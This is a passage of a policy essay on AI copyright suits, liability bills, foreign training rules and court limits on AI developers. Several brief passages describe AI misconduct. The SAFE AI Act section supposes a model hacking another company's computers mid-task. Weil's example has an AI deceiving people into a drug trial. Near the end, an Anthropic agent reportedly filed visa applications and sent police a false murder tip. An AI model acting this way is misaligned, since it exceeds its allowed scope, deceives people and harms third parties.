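On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department told Judge Stein, who is handling the *New York Times* case, in a filing that training a language model on written works is fair use. A federal statute lets the department state the government's interest in any pending suit without the judge's permission. *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says the filing appears to be the government's first direct intervention in the training cases.

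In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice divided a developer's work into collecting texts, training a model on them, and answering users, and defended only the training. It called training highly transformative because a model learns statistical patterns in language and does not use an article to inform or entertain a reader. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security*, the department left open whether developers had obtained and stored the texts lawfully, and whether particular answers infringe. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over how it had obtained and stored texts, so a judge could accept the department's whole argument and OpenAI could still owe a large sum.

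The department also attacked Judge Chhabria's theory that a model can harm authors by flooding the market with competing works. It argued that copyright protects authors from copies and close imitations, not from rival articles in the same genre. As a teenager, the writer Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department wrote that, by Chhabria's logic, Didion would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published. Chhabria had already rejected a similar comparison with schoolchildren.

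The national security argument has three steps:

1. The government needs advanced AI for work such as analyzing intelligence and improving weapons, and foreign adversaries want it for the same reasons.
2. A duty to license training texts would make American models harder and more expensive to develop.
3. Competitors in countries that often ignore American copyrights would not bear that cost, so the United States would lose ground to them.

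The department also raised domestic competition, writing that only the largest technology companies could afford the licenses and that most of the fees would go to old media companies with big archives.

The *Times* and four other news publishers replied on September 28 that the Justice Department's filing deserved "no weight at all", according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). They pointed out that the department had filed it days before the parties submitted their evidence. They argued that license fees are small next to what developers spend, that licenses already exist, and that the White House had encouraged licensing in March. They also accused the department of ignoring the Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training.

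That last complaint is only partly fair. The department did reject the report's version of the market-flooding theory, calling its reasoning "threadbare", but it did not discuss the report's view of copying from pirate sites. The publishers' complaint about cost is stronger. The department took no position on whether a licensing system would be workable, which Vivek Shah, the chief executive of the publisher Ziff Davis, has also criticized. It claimed that fees would slow American companies but did not estimate by how much. Anthropic has kept releasing models since it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which suggests that a large company can absorb a payment of that size.

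Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar who supports most of the filing, thinks cost is only part of the difficulty. He argues that music societies can license millions of works, but nobody could negotiate for the trillions of words that a leading model needs. He would be surprised if a judge cited national security as a reason for a particular reading of copyright law, though he thinks it could influence judges "below the surface".

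Sag disagrees with the department's strict separation of training from answers. He imagines a model trained only on the *Harry Potter* novels that reliably writes close imitations of them. He says it would be artificial to ignore that model's output when judging why its developer copied the books. He doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic would mind conceding this, because their models learn from a huge variety of texts and rarely behave that way.

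The department's own reasoning also limits the security argument. It objected that Chhabria's theory would rewrite copyright law, which it called a policy question for "the People and their elected representatives" (closing pages, reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit*, 2026). Publishers can make the same objection to an exception based on national security.

The filing may not represent the considered view of the whole government. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it surprised the Patent Office and the Copyright Office and that no career antitrust lawyers had signed it. President Trump fired the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, in May 2025, and she is still challenging her removal in court.

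The lawyers also stated in a footnote that the government had not authorized the copying. Under federal law, when a company copies a work for the government with the government's consent, the owner can sue only the United States, and only for money. OpenAI therefore lacks the tie to the government that helped AT&T win immunity in 2008.

### Bills that would help plaintiffs

Members of Congress have proposed changes in both directions. None of the bills in the table had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire.

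| Proposal | Sponsors | Effect on lawsuits | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act | Welch, Blackburn, Schiff and Hawley; Dean and Moran in the House | Owners could demand training records | Introduced 2025 and, in the House, January 2026 |
| CLEAR Act | Schiff and Curtis | Developers would have to disclose the works they used | Introduced February 2026 |
| COPIED Act | Cantwell, Blackburn and Heinrich | Owners could sue over training on works with digital labels of origin | Introduced 2025 |
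| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Owners could sue over training without consent | Introduced 2025 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn | New liability for training and for harm, with limits on state law | Discussion draft |
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin and Hawley | Injured people could bring federal product liability suits | Introduced 2025 |
| SAFE AI Act | Includes one Republican backer | Developers would be liable for some unintended actions of their models | Discussion draft |
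| RISE Act | Lummis | Developers would get a shield when professionals use their models | Introduced 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft | None announced | The government would have to convince a court before blocking a model | Leaked October 2026 |

The TRAIN and CLEAR Acts are meant to help authors find out whether a developer used their books, which they usually cannot do now. Under the TRAIN Act, a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer copied her work could get a subpoena from a court clerk for the developer's training records. If the developer refused, the court would presume that it had copied the work. The CLEAR Act, which the Council for Innovation Promotion (2026) welcomed as a step toward transparency, would require developers to file a notice with the Copyright Office about the protected works used to train a model. Neither bill would decide whether training is fair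 use, but both would make it cheaper to sue over it.

The COPIED Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would go further, each imposing civil liability for training on some or all copyrighted works, according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026). Such a statute could reverse the developers' victories in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, as the 1976 Copyright Act reversed the cable rulings.

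None of the bills that Giella lists would exempt AI training from copyright, and the White House plan doesn't include an exemption either. This fits the pattern of industries asking for a statute only after losing in court, since the leading developers have not yet lost on training itself.

Blackburn's draft also divides Republicans. She is an ally of the president and named the draft after him, but the law firm Alston & Bird found that it departs from his plan on copyright and developer liability and would repeal Section 230. The 291-page draft includes a duty of care for chatbot developers, whereas the White House warned against open-ended liability. Both plans would restrict the states.

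Some bills address injury suits. The AI LEAD Act would treat an AI system as a product, so a person harmed by a defective design or a missing warning could sue its developer under federal law. That would settle nationwide whether AI systems are products, a question Judge Conway answered only in part in the Character.AI case. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat circulated another draft bill meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

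The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. For example, a model might break into another company's computers while carrying out an ordinary task. Under negligence law, the developer could argue that it had taken reasonable care, or that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. Liability for the unintended action itself would probably leave less room for either argument. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

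Some states have already acted. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from defending a lawsuit by arguing that their AI caused the harm on its own. Another California law lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots that break the state's safety rules, for at least $1,000 per violation.

### Proposals that would protect developers

A federal statute that displaced state laws would reach further than a shield in any single state. Congress considered a temporary ban on enforcing state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The task force can argue that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, but it cannot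 override a valid law.

On the day the White House plan came out, Representative Don Beyer and four other Democrats responded by introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, Crossan and colleagues reported. The bill would repeal the president's order and block a moratorium on state AI laws.

Other proposals would protect developers more directly. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act covers cases in which a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI system and a client is hurt. The bill would protect a developer that had published the system's specifications and limitations and had not been reckless. The professional would still be responsible for the client. The bill is a safe harbor, like the 1998 copyright law for online services, because a developer that kept this information secret would lose the protection.

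A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, concerns much larger disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. It would shield a frontier model's developer from liability if the developer had published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The shield would matter most when ordinary carelessness caused the disaster, because victims could otherwise recover damages under negligence law. Unlike the vaccine act, the bill would not set up a fund to compensate them.

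Anthropic has proposed some limits on government power over developers. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

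The court test in Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, so a developer could release a model while its risks were still uncertain. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would keep the model off the market while regulators were uncertain. Safety tests can show that a model is able to help someone make a weapon, but it is much harder to prove that a catastrophe is about to happen. A court could fairly answer that the government must justify banning a product millions of people use. But the test would give judges less room to act than they have with an ordinary injunction, which requires a plaintiff to show likely irreparable harm, not a catastrophe.

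### Campaign money and the November elections

AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on political campaigns in 2025. Leading the Future, a committee that wants one national standard instead of many state laws, said it had raised $125 million that year. Its largest backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections through its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards.

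In these early figures, the industry's main committees have an advantage of more than nine to one, though both sides went on raising money. Together, the two industry totals nearly equal what the app companies spent on Proposition 22. But in that campaign the companies could put their own statute to the voters. A committee that helps a candidate win still needs a bill to come up for a vote and the new member to vote its way.

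Democrats won control of Congress in the elections on November 3, 2026. Nine days later, Digital Content Next, a trade group for online publishers, said the result opened new opportunities for publishers on copyright, according to Newsroom America. Democrats have been more skeptical of federal preemption, so Congress is now less likely to broadly shield AI companies from state law. Senator Maria Cantwell, a sponsor of the COPIED Act, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and is in line to lead it.

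The plaintiffs' bills still face obstacles after the elections. President Trump can veto them until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The current Congress, which has Republican majorities, sits until early January and could still attach a preemption clause to a must-pass bill. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but did not expect them to move quickly.

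Polls show public support for regulation in general. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Half of the adults in a Pew Research Center survey that year were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Both surveys are more than a year old, and neither shows how voters would feel about a ruling that took away a chatbot they use every day. Voters who support strict rules in a survey might still react to such a ruling as satellite customers did in 1999, when they were about to lose their channels.

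### How other countries have handled training

Most countries have no broad defense like American fair use, so developers there need a specific exception from the legislature. Japan created the most generous of the main exceptions in 2018. It allows anyone to copy works for data analysis, or for other purposes that do not involve enjoying what the works express, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Chatbots were not yet popular when the law passed, and few copyright owners expected a machine to compete with them.

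The European Union adopted a weaker exception in 2019, which did not protect OpenAI in Munich. Companies may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyze them, but owners can opt out by reserving their rights in machine-readable form. Research institutions may copy for science even if the owner objects. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must also have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and publish a summary of their training material.

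Britain's exception covers only noncommercial research. In December 2024 its government proposed to copy the European opt-out approach, but musicians and authors campaigned against it. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to make developers disclose their training material, and the House of Commons removed the requirement each time. The law that passed in June 2025 required the government only to study the issue and report on it. In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out plan.

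India may choose a compulsory license. In December 2025, a government committee proposed that developers could train on any lawfully obtained work and that owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue, as American cable companies do, to a single body that would distribute the money. India's main technology trade group objected and asked for an exemption instead.

Australia is the clearest current example of AI companies negotiating for a statute. The government ruled out a copyright exception for data analysis in October 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported the following July, in *Australia AI copyright fight*, that companies including Anthropic were offering to invest billions of dollars in data centers in return for permission to train on Australian works. The companies also proposed a fund for artists, and Anthropic wanted the question settled before it sold shares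 to the public, according to So (2026), in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to refuse. That month he said that companies should not train on Australian work unless the artist controlled its use and price, and that "Anything less, is theft". In the University of Melbourne article *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*, Morrow (2026) took this as good news for artists. But the attorney general's review continued, and the law firm Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* listed three models under consideration: a license set by statute, a collective license and a voluntary system.

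In September, Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that Australian ministers were again considering ways to allow AI training on Australian works. Under these options, a developer would get a safe harbor if it paid into a fund or signed a set number of licensing deals. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders wrote to Prime Minister Albanese on October 19 that the safe harbor would be a broad copyright exception "in all but name". They objected that owners who had signed no deal would lose control of their work because other owners had signed deals.

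On November 2 the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents film, music and publishing groups, said the plan could break Australia's treaty obligations. The government had still not published a bill, and lawyers expected a draft in early 2027. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026), a former head of the competition regulator has urged the government to rely on negotiation or the courts instead. He also warned of a constitutional challenge. Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when the government acquires property, so a safe harbor that pays owners too little could be challenged in court.

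## Which court limits on AI would last?

Australian ministers are considering relief for AI developers before any Australian court has ruled against one. American developers are more likely to ask Congress for relief after they lose in court. The loss could be a final ruling that unlicensed training infringes copyright, large injury verdicts against chatbot makers, an order halting a model until someone reviews its safety, or an antitrust decree.

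| Court limit | Closest precedent | Likeliest way it ends or changes | Chance that a statute lifts or weakens it within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training infringes | Online services' copyright liability, 1993–98 | Settlements and licenses, then perhaps a paid license set by statute | About 1 in 3 |
| Injury verdicts | Suits against cigarette companies, 1990s | Smaller awards on appeal, then settlements | About 1 in 4 |
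| Model halted | Engineered sugar beets, 2010–11 | A pause or a narrower order from an appeals court | About 1 in 10 |
| Competition decree | The telephone decree, 1982–96 | Expiry, or changes by a judge | Under 1 in 10 |

These chances are rough judgments, based on the historical range of one in eight to one in two and adjusted for who would want a statute and what they could trade for it. Another reader of the same cases could reasonably put any of them 10 or 15 percentage points higher or lower.

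### A final ruling against training

No such ruling is close. The Betamax case took just over seven years from complaint to final decision. At that pace, the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, which began in December 2023, would end in early 2031.

If the developers lose in court, the closest precedent is the bargain of 1998, when online services that had lost a copyright case got a safe harbor because studios and record companies needed Congress to pass a treaty bill. Copyright owners need Congress again, because the Cox ruling weakened their claims against internet providers. They also want a law against unauthorized digital copies of a performer's voice or face. Donaldson reports that the head of the Copyright Office told senators such a law is urgently needed. Developers could support legislation on either issue in exchange for relief on training.

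The two sides would be more evenly matched than many earlier opponents. Developers would have the support of their investors, their business customers and probably the Justice Department. Publishers, studios and record companies would be on the other side, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild, which according to Giella already back the TRAIN Act.

Copyright owners would also demand more for a deal than they did in 1998, because this time they would hold a final ruling worth billions of dollars. A deal could resemble the Music Modernization Act of 2018. Songwriters and publishers had sued Spotify over songs it streamed without paying the right people. Congress gave streaming services one blanket license for every song and created a body to collect the royalties. It also limited most owners who sued after 2017 to the royalties they were owed, as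 long as the service followed the new rules. In return, songwriters got a royalty standard closer to a market price, and the services agreed to pay for the collecting body. The act passed with no recorded vote against it in either chamber.

A paid license with a limit on past damages is therefore more likely than a free exemption. Congress could also help existing developers by accident, since a rule that restricted only future training would leave today's models alone and burden new competitors. In S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley raised this worry about a copyright provision, which he thought might end up "locking in an oligopoly."

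### How a license for training would work

Under a compulsory license, owners could not refuse. A collective license is voluntary: owners authorize an organization to license their works together. Most proposals for a compulsory version have the same basic parts:

1. A developer registers and may then copy any work it has obtained lawfully.
2. A tribunal sets the royalty, usually as a share of revenue, and revises it periodically. Plagiarism Today's *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* (2025) suggests the Copyright Royalty Board, which already does this for music.
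3. Collecting bodies for books, music, news and pictures divide the money among owners.

Business Standard's *India's Bold Proposal on AI & Copyright* (2025) describes a plan in which a committee of experts would set royalty rates, courts could review them, and a developer would owe nothing until it sold a product. Developers would not have to disclose their training data, so a collecting body would have to divide the money by formula instead of by use.

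The sums for a single author could be small. Suppose that:

- AI developers earn $50 billion a year in the United States from models trained on protected works.
- The royalty is 1%, about what a cable system pays for its first distant signal.
- The collecting bodies spend 15% of the money on administration.
- Books get 20% of what is left, split equally among 5 million titles.

The 1% royalty raises $500 million, and $425 million remains after expenses. Books receive $85 million, or $17 per title per year. An author who splits that equally with a publisher gets $8.50. The Anthropic settlement should pay $3,127 for each claimed work, as much as a title would earn in 184 years at $17 a year. A 5% royalty would raise the payment to $85 per title a year. If half the money went to 10 billion web pages, each page would earn about two cents a year at the 1% rate, less than it would cost to find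 the owner. Samuelson expects transaction costs to far exceed the payouts.

A ruling against developers would also make a cheap license harder to pass. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, damages for 5 million timely registered books would be $3.75 billion, or 44 years of the royalties in the example, so owners with that claim would not settle for 1%.

Authors object most to losing the choice of whether to license their work. Many do not want AI companies to train on it at any price, as PYMNTS, a payments-industry news site, points out. The U.S. Copyright Office warns in *Generative AI Training* (2025) that a compulsory license fixes rates and can lock in practices. Congress, for example, left the two-cent piano-roll royalty unchanged for almost 70 years. Most people who commented to the office on compulsory licensing opposed it or raised concerns, according to Complete Music Update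 (2025).

Developers would pay for something that American judges have so far mostly let them do for free. Critics of the Indian plan call it a tax on innovation. Samuelson notes that the largest companies might not mind, because a licensing duty would keep out smaller rivals. Payment may not protect authors from competition either, according to *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026). For example, a license could give developers more and better text, which they could use to build models that replace more writers.

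A report described by PYMNTS estimates that a compulsory license with a modest royalty would be worth $14 billion a year more to society than the next best option. The report argues that getting permission from every owner costs too much, and that letting owners opt out shrinks the supply of data without paying anyone to create more. The Copyright Office prefers voluntary collective licenses, with a separate organization for each kind of work. Owners could refuse to join, but a developer that trained on a nonmember's book could still be sued.

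### Treaties and the Takings Clause

Copyright treaties let a country limit owners' rights only in certain special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner. The main treaty, the Berne Convention, specifically allows compulsory licenses for recording songs and relaying broadcasts, but has no such clause for books. A compulsory license covering every kind of work for some of the world's largest companies is hard to call a special case, though paying owners would reduce the harm to them.

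The treaties would probably not stop Congress. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel found that an American exemption for bars and shops that play broadcast music violated its rules. The United States paid Europe about $3.3 million and kept the exemption. American courts do not strike down statutes for breaching copyright treaties. Congress could also apply the license only to American works, since the treaties mainly protect foreign authors, though developers would still need permission for foreign books.

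The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes, would matter more. The closest case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given the government safety data on its pesticides, and Congress let regulators use that data to consider rivals' applications if the rivals paid an amount that arbitrators could set. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking of data Monsanto had submitted while the law guaranteed secrecy, but not of data it submitted after Congress changed the rules. The Court refused to block the program because Monsanto could sue the government for any loss that the rivals' payments didn't cover.

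By that reasoning, authors could not block a training license, but those who had published before it might recover money from the Treasury if the royalty was too low. Their claim would be much weaker if the courts had already held that training is fair use, because a license would then give authors a payment they had no right to before, as the 1909 Act did for composers. A final ruling against the developers would therefore make a license cost more for the public as well as for the companies.

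### A fix, a deadlock or a private deal

David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, expected appeals courts to disagree, the Supreme Court to decide, and Congress then to pass "a legislative fix," according to All-In Predictions (2025), a site that tracks forecasts from a technology podcast.

The history of such rulings partly supports him. The Supreme Court has ruled on whether copyright law applied to piano rolls, cable television, home taping, file-sharing software and Aereo's streaming of broadcast television. Congress replaced the first two rulings and made the winning industry pay copyright owners. It left the other three in place, although its rules on digital locks narrowed the home taping ruling, known as the Betamax decision. Both replacements date from before 1980. If AI developers win in the Supreme Court and Congress acts, these precedents suggest that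 it would make them pay copyright owners too.

Others advise Congress to wait, which may have the same result as a deadlock. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, urged senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2025) to let the appeals courts and perhaps the Supreme Court finish first. He agrees that the training in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* was fair use. Perlmutter told the Senate in May 2026 that legislation may be premature until fair use proves unable to handle AI, partly because a law would be so hard to word. Waiting worked in 1908, when the affected groups were ready to bargain, but it failed for drug patents because the technology companies had come to like the rulings.

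The blog Illusion of More, which favors copyright owners, predicts that Congress will neither broaden nor narrow fair use. Its post *"Fair Use" Is Not a Great Business Plan* argues that fair use depends on the facts of each case and that owners who lost would do better to seek a new section of the law. The best evidence for deadlock is that Congress has not overturned any court limit since 2000 in the ordinary commercial disputes covered by the table of 19. But the 2018 music law shows that Congress can still pass copyright legislation when the industries bring it an agreed text.

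The third prediction, and the most likely outcome for the next few years, is that private deals will make a statute unnecessary. Anthropic settled, publishers are already selling licenses, and owners tend to stop pressing for a law once they have new income. But these deals tend to leave out individual creators. Samuelson observes that developers make deals with publishers because publishers can deliver data in bulk. Developers have little reason to approach a single novelist or photographer. A class action can cover more people, but the Google Books case shows that a judge may refuse a settlement that licenses future uses. Private deals would probably satisfy the groups with the most influence in Congress and leave everyone else without a remedy.

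### Large verdicts against chatbot makers

Damages can grow quickly, as they have for the social media company Meta. It faces a $25 billion penalty, imposed after a jury found that it had misled users about privacy, and a $17 billion settlement with states over teenagers' mental health (Olson, 2026, *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*). Meta expects to win its appeal of the penalty, and legal experts think a higher court will at least reduce it.

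Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, in coordinated cases that repeat many of the claims against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These suits make the cigarette litigation the closest precedent. In that litigation, the states had a financial interest and could settle without Congress.

Developers seeking a liability shield would have the support of their investors and professional users. Parents, trial lawyers and attorneys general of both parties would oppose them. In exchange for the shield, developers could offer age checks, outside audits and a compensation fund like the one for vaccines. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have instead introduced a bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when their AI agents hack other systems (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable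 for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Developers' best argument for a liability shield would be that lawsuits threaten the supply of AI, and so far that argument is weak. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, but its users have many other chatbots, unlike the families who depended on the last maker of the DTP vaccine. A shield would become more likely if insurers stopped covering AI altogether, or if hospitals and government agencies stood to lose a system they depended on.

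AI companies' own warnings may hurt them in front of juries. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, point out that a plaintiff can use the warnings to prove that a company foresaw the danger, and they expect corporate lawyers to push executives to say less. The same warnings could help in Congress, because the vaccine and aircraft laws give less protection to makers that hid information, and a developer that had published its concerns could say it had hidden nothing.

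### Weil's case for lawsuits

Gabriel Weil thinks the public needs large damage awards. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he reasons that regulators cannot list the steps that would make very capable AI systems safe, because nobody yet knows them. Liability does not require such a list, because developers who must pay for the harm they cause have a reason to look for safer methods and to delay a release when they are unsure it is safe.

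Ordinary damages cannot cover the worst risks, because a company that caused a catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full. Insurance would not cover the rest, since policies tend to be capped at around $10 billion, as Weil says in Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

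His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into joining it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive another $20 million.

Courts could adopt part of this plan by themselves. They already make people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, pay for the resulting harm even if they were careful. Weil considers adding advanced AI to that list a modest step, though he expects judges to need persuading. Punitive damages are harder because courts normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would satisfy due process. Weil's example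 requires an award of 200 times the ordinary damages. A legislature could not simply remove the limit, because it comes from the Constitution, but Weil thinks a statute that warned companies in advance might help. He also wants developers to carry insurance that rises with the danger of their models, which only a legislature could require.

Weil accepts that lawsuits would do little about a catastrophe that arrived without smaller accidents first, and that they could not hold a company liable when its release pushed rivals to move too fast. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, adds that liability without fault could discourage open-source models and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

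His plan also has to survive Congress, and the nuclear industry is a discouraging precedent. In 1988 Congress restricted punitive damages for nuclear accidents, four years after the Supreme Court allowed them in the Silkwood case, where a jury had awarded $10 million. Illinois also limited damages for fingerprint privacy violations, less than 18 months after White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion. In both cases, companies could object that damages were unpredictable as well as large.

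Weil's formula has the same weakness, because it depends on a jury's estimate of a very small probability. If an expert persuaded the jury that the chance of catastrophe was 0.02% instead of 0.2%, punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Insurers would find such awards hard to price and might do what vaccine insurers did.

Weil has partly anticipated this. He wants legislators to set the rules before the first disaster, and says he is not arguing for judges to make them. That advice fits the history, since a rule chosen by a legislature already has supporters there, while a surprising verdict has only the plaintiffs behind it. But it will be hard to follow, as Weil told Filan that many state legislators he had spoken to were afraid to oppose the technology lobby. He also wants any federal safety law to include a savings clause, which would state that the law does not affect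 injury suits.

### An order halting a model

A judge would first need a legal basis for such an order, which federal law does not clearly provide. A state consumer-protection suit or a future regulator might provide one. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

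How long a court order halting an AI model lasted would probably depend on how many people already used the model. The order in the sugar beet case, where nearly all growers depended on the engineered seed, lasted under six months. An appeals court paused the order against Uber and Lyft after ten days. A judge who halted a popular chatbot could expect a similar pause, followed by a narrower order that let the model run with safeguards. Business customers and any government agency that used the chatbot would press for that outcome. Safety groups would oppose it, perhaps with quiet support from rival developers.

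If a court halted a chatbot, its users could switch to a competitor, just as growers could plant ordinary alfalfa when a court banned planting the genetically engineered kind. They would be less angry than the satellite customers of 1999, who faced losing their channels. An unreleased model has no users, so an order against it could last much longer. The alfalfa ban lasted almost four years, and an AI developer could lose its lead in even six months.

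Congress would rarely need to act, because an appeals court, an agency or a newer model would usually make the order irrelevant first. The main exception would be a model the executive branch badly wanted, which Congress could approve by name in a spending law, as it did the Mountain Valley Pipeline. No court has issued an order of this kind against a frontier developer, so this is the least certain of the four forecasts.

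### A competition decree

Of the court limits on AI so far, the order restricting how Google distributes Gemini is the most likely to last, because other AI companies benefit from it. OpenAI wants access to Google's search results, and every other chatbot maker gains if phone companies can offer more than one chatbot. To overturn the order, Google would have to lobby against much of its own industry, as the regional telephone companies did for more than 13 years.

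The Google order is due to expire after six years, before a campaign as long as the regional telephone companies' could succeed. Google also has better options than lobbying Congress. It can win its appeal, ask the judge to change the order, or persuade the Justice Department to support a weaker one. The department recommended loosening the telephone decree after only five years. It is also unclear what bargain Congress could strike with Google. In 1996 the regional companies opened their local networks in return for entry into long distance, but Google already operates in the markets its order covers.

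### What is new about AI

Leading AI developers are richer than any of the industries in the table of 19 limits were when they sought relief. Their wealth will let them keep operating through years of appeals, but it also weakens their case for protection. Senators can believe that a small vaccine business might close, but a company that raises billions of dollars at a time will struggle to convince them that it can't afford royalties or insurance.

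AI also reached the public faster than the video recorder did. About 5 million American households owned a recorder when the Supreme Court ruled on it. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its release. Those users would matter most if a ruling threatened every chatbot at once, as a broad ruling on training might.

The national security argument has a mixed record. It helped telephone companies in 2008, when the government was involved in the conduct at issue. In March 2026 Ross Intelligence told the Third Circuit that finding fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). The court ruled unanimously against Ross six months later. The argument would probably be more persuasive from a company whose models the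 military uses, and more persuasive in Congress than in court.

Public distrust works against legislation that would shield AI developers. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill out visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and that Anthropic disclosed this months later. The White House then ordered the leading developers to report any such incidents. A serious accident would probably make Congress more willing to regulate developers and less willing to shield them, at least for a time.

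Unusually, some leaders of the AI industry are asking for regulation. In September, executives of several large AI companies called for slower development. According to Jung (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, Anthropic has argued that courts should read federal preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of the states. Piano-roll makers and cable companies also supported laws that would bind them, but mainly in return for access to other people's work.

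The two sides of the AI debate have something to trade. Safety advocates need a statute because courts have set no safety standards for frontier models, and developers want one national rule. The Senate draft already combines a duty to take reasonable care with an override of state law. If a bill like that passed, its wording on state law could end many injury suits without mentioning any verdict. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* argued that the proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules was written so broadly that it would have blocked suits by people whom AI had injured or defrauded. Injured people are therefore more likely to lose their right to sue through one clause of a popular safety law than through an open vote to protect AI companies.
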